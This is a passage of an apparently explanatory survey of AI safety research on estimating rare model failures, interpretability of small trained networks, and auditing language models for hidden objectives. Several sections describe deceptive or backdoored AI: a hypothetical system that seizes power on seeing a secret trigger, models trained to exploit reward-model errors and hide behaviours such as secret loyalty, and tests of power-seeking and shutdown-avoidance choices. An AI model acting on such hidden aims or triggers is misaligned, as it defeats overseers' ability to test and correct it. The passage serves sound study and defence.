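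The alternative is to learn the probabilities from experience. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that collects runs of an agent, sorts the situations in them into a limited number of states, and estimates how often each state leads to each of the others. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state is easy to calculate. The monitor can warn people during a run if this probability gets too high. With enough sampled runs, the estimate is likely to be within a chosen distance of the true value.

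This guarantee assumes that the agent and its surroundings form a Markov chain with those states. Suppose we sampled the three-symbol model many times and treated AA and BA as one state, because both end in A. B would come next 30% of the time. That average gives the right total for predictions made at the start, 0.30 + 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.426. But a monitor that used it while watching a particular run would overestimate the risk after AA, where the true figure is 10%, and underestimate it after BA, where the true figure is 80%.

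The estimate also applies only while the agent's surroundings behave as they did in the sampled runs. If a website changes its error messages, or an attacker starts planting instructions in search results, the frequencies of outcomes may change even though the model's weights haven't.

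## Experiments in estimating rare outcomes

*Monte Carlo sampling* estimates how likely an outcome is by running a network many times and counting how often the outcome occurs. It works well for common outcomes, but rare ones require far too many runs.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose an outcome has a small probability p and we run the network N times. We expect to see the outcome about pN times, and the count typically differs from this by about √(pN). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(pN), so for an error of 10% we need to see the outcome about 100 times.

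| Probability of the outcome | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion |

(The first row uses the exact formula, √((1 − p)/(pN)), which gives a slightly smaller error for common outcomes.)

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many weights the network has or how many sequences it could generate, so we can estimate the probability of a common outcome with few runs even when the exact probability is #P-hard to calculate. Longer answers require more computation per run, but not more runs.

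Counting how often an outcome occurs is useless for estimating its probability when the outcome is too rare for the number of runs. If the probability is one in a million and we do 10,000 runs, then 99% of the time we see nothing and estimate zero. The other 1% of the time, our estimate is at least 100 times too high. Once the probability p is below 1/N, where N is the number of runs, counting has a larger average squared error than always estimating zero.

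*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives two reasons to care about outcomes this rare. People may use a system on far more inputs than its developers tested. The inputs may also change, especially if someone picks them to cause trouble, so an outcome that was one in a billion may become common.

### Searching for rare inputs, or extrapolating to them

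Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They drew most of the tokens in each input independently. The models always output the most likely next token, so the only randomness was in the input. The task was to estimate how often a model would output one particular token.

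To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each estimation method to the computation needed for about 65,000 runs.

Two of the methods used *importance sampling*. Boyd and colleagues' version forces an event to happen and corrects for the forcing, but here nobody knew in advance which inputs would produce the target token, so the methods had to make promising inputs more common. Suppose the model outputs the target only when two positions in the input both contain the word "gato", and each does so with probability 1/1,000. The true probability is one in a million. If we instead put "gato" in each position half the time, a quarter of the runs produce the target. Each position now has "gato" 500 times as often as before, so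 we count each success as only 1/500 × 1/500, or 0.000004. A quarter of that is the true probability, one in a million.

One method rated each token at each position by how much it raised the target's score on average, and drew higher-rated tokens more often. The other took a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raised the target's score. It could therefore find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

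The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activations just before the output, and estimates how often they would be extreme enough to produce the target. It doesn't need to find any input that does so. Suppose the model produces the target only when two unrelated quantities are both unusually high, and each is high in one run out of 1,000. In 65,536 runs, each is high about 66 times, but we probably never see both high together. We can still pair the first quantity from every run with the second from every run, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial runs. Both quantities are high in about 4,300 of them, or one in a million. This estimate is right only if the two quantities are in fact unrelated.

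Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method estimated the probability of a rare output after splitting the activations into two uncorrelated parts. A simpler method assumed that the gap between the target output's score and the top score followed a normal distribution.

Both versions of importance sampling were more accurate than the pairing method. The bell curve came last and was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The random walk did best on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates from all the methods with a formula fitted to other target tokens, whose true probabilities they knew. This adjustment wouldn't be available in practice, because nobody knows the true probabilities of a real system's rare failures.

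Importance sampling also fails when nobody can find the rare inputs. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. No one knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a particular string of bits, so a search would find nothing and the estimate would be zero. Treating the bits as coin flips gives a sensible estimate of 1/2^256. A model with a secret trigger phrase could be just as hard to search.

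These experiments were also much simpler than the cases people worry about. The outcome was a single token, which a developer could filter out, whereas a dangerous plan might take an agent thousands of tokens and many exchanges with the outside world.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test what would happen when many more people use a model. The same query can get a harmless answer most of the time and a harmful one occasionally, so they measured the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, even if it was tiny. They then forecast how high this probability would be for the worst query in a much larger set.

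Suppose the worst of 100 test queries gets a harmful answer with probability 10^−8, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 10^−1. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answers, but could still predict that somebody would soon find a query that gets one about one time in ten.

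Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a nearly straight line once the score is high enough. This pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

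In the main experiments by Jones and colleagues, one model wrote 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line-fitting method.

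In most of these tests, the "harmful answer" was one fixed sentence or keyword, because calculating the model's probability of producing a given text takes only one pass. A real harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so in a smaller test Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

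The researchers also wrote 100,000 instructions that told a model to act as, for example, a health or sales assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecasts of the worst case in the larger set were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve method. The improvement is small, and a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

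Many queries that each have a small chance of producing a harmful answer can together be as dangerous as one query with a large chance. If people send a million queries and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. The forecast can also be used to estimate this combined risk, but for a single fixed sentence it was off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test queries.

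All these forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the test data. The experiments checked this for query sets up to about 900 times larger than the test set, but a popular model receives billions of queries. Jones and colleagues argue that going further needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. This is reasonable if the worst queries are stronger versions of ones already in the test, but not if they work in a different way. If one query in a million contains a password that always triggers the harmful behaviour, we can't predict that behaviour from the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary queries.

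The forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test cases where this assumption fails, such as when attackers adapt to the model.

### Reasoning with averages

All the methods so far run the network on inputs, even if they choose the inputs carefully. ARC wants to estimate probabilities from the weights without running the network, by assuming that quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

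Christiano and colleagues illustrate this kind of estimate by adding up the sixth digit after the decimal point of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before doing any arithmetic, we can guess 4.5 for each digit, which gives a total of 90. If we work out that the digit for 101 is 5, we raise the estimate to 90.5 and keep the other nineteen guesses. Working out all twenty digits gives a total of 78. Christiano and colleagues call a procedure that updates estimates like this a *heuristic estimator*. It resembles a proof checker, but it produces a best guess instead of accepting or rejecting a proof. They argue that it should never be able to predict its own errors, because if it could predict that the next digit would probably lower the estimate, the estimate should already be lower.

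Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this idea to multilayer perceptrons with random weights. (The lead author isn't the Wu of the 2024 experiments.) For each individual network, they estimated the average output when the inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution. The probability of an outcome is also an average, of a quantity that is 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise.

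Instead of following individual inputs through the network, their method follows a summary of all the inputs at once:

1. Start with the mean and variance of each input, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two rise and fall together.
2. Calculate the same numbers for each neuron's weighted sum. This step is exact.
3. Estimate how relu changes these numbers, treating the sums as roughly bell-shaped.
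4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and read off the mean of the output.

We can estimate the average output of a tiny network by hand. Let h1 = relu(x1), h2 = relu(x2) and output = relu(h1 − h2), where x1 and x2 are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Then h1 and h2 each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so their difference has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. If the difference were normally distributed, the average output would be 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.33, but the true average is 0.28.

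The estimate is too high because the distribution of h1 − h2 isn't a bell curve. For example, h1 − h2 is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. The method can correct for this by tracking more statistics. Means, variances and covariances are the first two orders of a series called *cumulants*. The higher orders are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how a distribution differs from one. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is and whether three neurons vary together in a way that their pairwise covariances don't capture.

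These corrections take a lot of computation. For a layer with 256 neurons, the second-order table has 65,536 entries, the third-order table has about 17 million and the fourth-order table has 4.3 billion. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the largest table, which speeds up the calculation by a factor roughly equal to the network's width.

The method is also more accurate in wider networks. A neuron in a wide layer sums many small contributions, so the result is closer to a bell curve than h1 − h2 is. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width. With cumulants up to third order, doubling the width cuts this error to about an eighth once the network is wide enough.

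The method works only because Wu and colleagues handle each neuron's variance separately from the covariances between different neurons. Those covariances shrink as the network gets wider, so rough formulas are accurate enough for them, but the variances don't shrink. When Wu and colleagues left out the separate handling and a related correction, the error no longer fell as width increased.

### How much faster than sampling

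Wu and colleagues proved that, for wide enough networks, their method reaches a given accuracy faster than Monte Carlo sampling by a factor of about n. The theorem concerns the average over random weights and treats the number of layers as fixed. It applies only to accuracies that sampling would need at least about n² runs to reach. The proof covers networks with polynomial activations, but the experiments used relu.

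At a width of 256, the results depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the method compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times as efficient |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times as efficient |
| 8 | worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants |

A wider network would restore the advantage at eight layers, according to the theorem. But Wu and colleagues don't know whether any method of this kind can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

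In the test on rare outcomes, a check of whether the value was above 3 replaced the last ReLU, so the average output became a probability. With the same amount of computation as the new method, sampling could do 5,695 runs, which makes it useless for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The new method had an error of less than 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and sampling would need more than six million runs to match that. The new method also beat every alternative tested until the probability was close to one in 57 million.

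These networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything. Random weights make it safe to treat many quantities as unrelated, but training changes the weights so that neurons work together. The method has no guarantee for trained networks, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that good methods are hard to design even for tiny trained ones.

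Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates got worse as the weights became less random.

### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and the contest site AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on these results, with a prize pool of $100,000. The networks still have random weights. According to AIcrowd, contestants may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed amount of computation.

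According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, the first main round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, four times as deep as in the warm-up. The cumulant method performed much worse in deeper networks. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries from August 2026, cites a test in which the third-order version was 46 times better than sampling at four layers but only 1.3 times better at 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory.

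Small errors in the estimated means build up from layer to layer in these networks, and attempts to correct them along the way often made things worse. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one team started with an estimator based on means and covariances and ended with an improved form of sampling that scored 23 times better.

The best published entries used improved sampling. Some teams replaced random inputs with a carefully spaced set of 66,048 directions, so that no region was over- or under-represented by chance. The most accurate entry combined sampling with reasoning from the weights. It first used a quick calculation to identify neurons that are almost always off or almost always on, which are easy to handle, and then used samples for the rest.

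However, the leading entrants had errors about a hundred times smaller and hadn't published their methods when the survey appeared, so the first round doesn't show whether sampling is the best approach at this depth. According to the survey, errors this small are also close to the noise in the reference answers, which come from a very large sample.

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second round used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each and set a submission deadline of 17 October 2026. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on depth divided by width. This ratio is eight times smaller than in the first round, so these networks should suit cumulants better.

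### Could reasoning always match sampling?

The Alignment Research Center's larger bet is a conjecture it calls the *matching sampling principle*. *Competing with sampling* states roughly that each kind of network has an estimator that reasons from the weights, and that each setting of the weights has an explanation, not much longer than the weights themselves, that the estimator can use. With that explanation and the computing time of N runs of the network, the estimator's mean squared error would be no larger than that of N random samples.

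If the network had only one input, the explanation could just contain the answer. The full version therefore gives the network a second input, a randomly chosen context. The estimator must do as well as sampling on average over all contexts, and there are too many contexts for the explanation to contain the answer for each one.

The conjecture also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is that an estimate can never rely on untried inputs behaving like the ones already tried. Suppose a network takes 100 on-off inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and we try 100 random settings of the inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2^100, which is practically zero, because it counts the 100 outputs it has checked and keeps the estimate of 0 for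 the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation, and the estimator needs that explanation to get the average right.

One reason to expect reasoning to keep up with sampling is ARC's argument that an error too large to be a coincidence must have a cause in the circuit. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a difference that about 10,000 runs would reveal. The cause might be that two parts of the circuit share inputs and therefore tend to agree, and the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 settings happen to give 1. Then the explanation only has to identify those ten inputs, and the estimator can try all 1,024 settings.

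The conjecture doesn't conflict with the hardness theorems, because sampling can't calculate exact probabilities either. ARC reports estimators that compete with sampling on random logical formulas and on the permanents of random matrices, although finding exact answers to both problems is #P-hard in general.

ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these networks have more structure to exploit. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the network that they are independent. The probability of all three is 10^−18. We would need about 10^18 runs to see all three occur together once, but only a few million to roughly estimate the probability of each condition.

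ARC expects that the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, since only the estimator has to use it. This would avoid a major difficulty with extracting rules, which is that a network may have none short enough for people to follow. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, in which an explanation is good if it helps us estimate what the network will do.

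Someone still has to find the explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code is no help in understanding it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would not explain it. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. It conjectures that this would take about as much computation as the training itself.

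So far this is mostly a plan. ARC reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, where only the second layer is trained. The same researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and feeding it to an estimator, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Objections from a former insider

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, doubts that the approach can work for real systems. He gave his reasons in *Low Probability Estimation*, before the 2026 results. The main experimental evidence at the time came from Wu and Hilton, who found that the method closest to ARC's ideas performed worse than importance sampling. The 2026 results partly address this, but only for random networks.

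His other objections still apply. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and two prompts in 10,000 meet each condition. If the conditions are independent, about eight prompts per trillion meet all three. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too, in which case the real figure could be thousands of times higher. This correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so nobody can determine it from the model's weights.

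ARC replies that we can learn such facts from samples of real prompts. It considers this safe because training may have shaped a network to look good in tests, while nothing has shaped real prompts to mislead testers. But a correlation among very rare prompts may not show up in any sample of manageable size.

Matolcsi also asks how anyone could estimate the chance that a chatbot, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and if the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds. ARC usually answers that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows" about the probability. Matolcsi writes that he tried hard to understand what this means and still can't explain it.

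Finally, Matolcsi takes up an example from Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. An AI system might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored, and then try to seize power. Anyone who finds the factors can prove to the system that they have been found. Until then, a test could include them only by an astronomically unlikely guess. Even a perfect estimator would therefore report that the probability of such an attempt is close to zero for any set of inputs that people could write down today, and training the system to lower that probability would hardly change what it does when the factors appear. He says ARC acknowledges this problem, but he knows of no proposed solution.

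## Experiments on networks trained on known rules

In controlled experiments, researchers know which task they trained the network to do, such as arithmetic, finding a route on a street map, or pursuing an aim it has to hide. They still have to find out which procedure the network uses. Even for networks trained only to add two numbers, they have argued for years about what that procedure is.

### Adding with waves

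In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right too. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

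Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. To add a and b, the network works like this:

1. Look up the sine and cosine of w×a and w×b.
2. Combine them with a school trigonometry formula, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching formula for the sine.
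3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine is highest at zero, so the right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less.

With a single wave, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, just below the right answer's 1. This network added up the scores from five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high on one wave scores low on others.

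Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five waves from the output scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except the five waves cut its error by 70%. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula built from a single wave, and replacing their activations with the formula's values didn't change the accuracy.

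Their explanation also revealed progress during training that did not appear in the test results. The wave circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on the unseen sums stayed poor. Performance jumped later, when the training procedure, which also penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours. One version learned how much attention to give each number, as Nanda and colleagues' network did, while the other used constant attention. The angle-adding formula, which they call the Clock, accounted for only about 75% of the variation in the second network's scores, while a different formula, the Pizza, accounted for 99%.

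The Pizza method takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and both midpoints lie between the centre and 2. The sums 6 + 10 and 7 + 9 also make 4, but their midpoints lie on the opposite side, between the centre and 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. This doesn't require multiplying the inputs, which relu neurons do badly.

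The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. 5 + 11 also makes 4, but the midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same trouble. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network, it got 33% of the sums right and failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles, on which the numbers wind around at different speeds, it got 91% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

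Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) similarly report that, among thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks, those that performed equally well could have very different internal solutions.

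Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion about addition in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks and examined neurons that shared a wave as a group, instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, which is the pattern midpoints make. The supposed Clock network also responded more strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

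Several of the same researchers had already proposed a more general description in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025). They compared the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each wave narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that fits all the waves. If this description is right, the number of waves should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. The researchers counted the waves in networks trained on clocks of many sizes, and the counts fitted this prediction well.

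Part of this dispute is about how much detail an explanation needs. All these researchers agree that the networks combine several waves, but they disagree about how the first layers combine two points on a circle. This detail matters for predicting mistakes because the midpoint method, unlike the Clock, is weakest when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle.

### Reordering five objects

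Researchers have had a similar argument about networks that combine reorderings of five objects, which can be put in 120 different orders. The network gets two reorderings and has to find the single reordering that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Reorderings, like the numbers on a clock, form what mathematicians call a *group*.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the circle method to groups in general. According to the paper, the network represents each reordering by a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and finds the reordering whose matrix matches the product.

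Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup but reached a different conclusion. They think each neuron tests a simple fact, such as whether object 1 ends up in place 5. If the first reordering moves object 1 to place 2, it ends up in place 5 only if the second reordering moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5. The neuron receives one number for the place where the first reordering puts object 1, and another for the place from which the second reordering fills place 5. The first number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5 respectively, and the second has the opposite sign. If both places are place 2, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. The total is 0 only when the two places match, so any other total shows that object 1 does not end up in place 5. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of object and place, and together they identify the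 reordering.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. The matrices in these networks shuffle a small set of points among themselves. In a network trained to reorder four objects, Wu and colleagues found four such points in the weights, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. Shuffling five points is the same as reordering five objects, so a neuron that uses these matrices also tracks where an object goes.

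The new account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another kind of the same size. The more common kind shuffles five points and needs at least 25 neurons, one for each pair of points, while the rarer kind shuffles ten points and needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues then turned the accounts into compact proofs of accuracy. They trained 100 networks on reorderings of five objects. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks the proofs guaranteed nothing, and many of these networks turned out not to fit the account. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. Stander and colleagues' account gave no useful guarantee for any network, although Wu and colleagues accept that their way of turning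 it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with experiments that changed the network's activations. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network that the account couldn't describe, and the results still appeared to support the account. The experiments were therefore only weak evidence that the account was right, although a different result could have shown that it was wrong.

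The latest work, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explains why training produces such neurons. It proves that training drives each neuron towards a single *irreducible representation*, a family of matrices that can't be split into smaller ones. For addition on a clock, this means a single wave, whichever is strongest in the neuron's random starting weights. The proof covers networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying relu, and it assumes that training includes every possible pair. It therefore supports the observation about matrices but doesn't settle how the relu networks in the dispute combine them.

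### A network with 432 weights

Clocks and reorderings have a neat mathematical structure, which gives researchers a good idea of what to look for. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks with less of this structure. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

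| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How far ARC has explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | wrong about once in 13,000 lists | fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partly |

ARC judges its explanations partly by whether reasoning from the weights estimates the network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. This standard comes from its matching sampling principle.

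For the smallest network, reasoning from the weights is clearly more efficient than sampling. The neurons' on-off patterns divide all possible pairs of numbers into six regions, and in each region the network compares the two numbers with slightly different weights. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights on the two numbers are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost the same. A handful of calculations gives an estimated error rate of about one in 13,000, and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate it as well.

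The other way to judge an explanation is *surprise accounting*, which measures how much good luck it leaves unexplained. Finding that a weight is positive, when it could just as easily have been negative, counts as one bit of surprise. For the smallest network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for comparisons in four of the regions, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities, for a total of 40. An explanation is complete if its total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

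Going through the regions one by one doesn't work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially and the surprise grows with it. For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the work by treating nearly symmetrical parts as identical. For the 432-weight network, ARC had to look for features instead.

That network has 16 neurons and reads the list one number at a time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest number read before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. After the network reads 3 and then 9, for example, these two neurons hold 3 and 6. Other neurons store the maximum of the list with one number left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained network.

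But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the ones in its hand-built version. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and approximation errors grew as the analysis reached more complicated neurons. ARC therefore couldn't estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and it would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

Nanda and colleagues' network has more than 200,000 weights, hundreds of times as many, yet they describe it as fully reverse-engineered. One reason is that its weights repeat a few simple waves, so a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to reverse-engineer. They also used a looser standard, showing that their formula could replace most neurons without harming the network's performance, whereas ARC also requires an account of the leftover errors.

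### Accurate predictions without the true map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used taxi rides in Manhattan to test a common assumption among engineers, that a network that predicts well has learned the rules of its domain. They took the start and end points of real rides and built routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They then trained transformers on these routes, without showing them the map, to predict the next direction, such as "north" or "east".

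The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's current location.

A simple game shows why these measures can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

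Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences of moves. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow exactly the same continuations, and two routes that end at different intersections should differ in at least one continuation. The taxi networks did poorly on these tests. When the researchers drew a map from the networks' routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and streets that passed over other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

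A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained on orbits learns the law of gravity. They simulated planets moving around a sun according to Newton's laws and trained a transformer on sequences of 1,000 positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet instead of its position. If the network had already learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough.

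The network predicted forces poorly. When a program searched for a formula to fit those predictions, it produced a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed with the set of solar systems the researchers used. Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

The orbit network didn't need the law of gravity to predict positions. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so each planet followed an ellipse, which Kepler's laws describe without any notion of force. The experiment also measures how a network behaves after further training, which changes its weights. A poor result could mean that the original network hadn't learned the law of gravity, or that it had and the further training didn't use it. In practice the difference may not matter, because Vafa and colleagues found that models with better results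 on such tests also did better when adapted to new tasks that depended on the same rules.

The addition experiments avoid this problem because researchers can test a network on every possible sum. If it gets all of them right, its outputs follow the correct rule, even if nobody knows how it computes them. Researchers can't test every route across Manhattan this way.

### Searching for a hidden aim

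Researchers can also teach a language model an unwanted aim and ask other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with a model trained to seek high scores from *reward models*, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on documents describing supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors that it had seen only in the documents, so it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

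Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they found the aim using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the aim.

This result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. The data contained documents describing the errors at length, so anyone who searched it for the right topic could find strong clues. If an aim arose by accident in ordinary training, the data wouldn't contain documents describing it.

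Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, deferring too readily to the user or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools.

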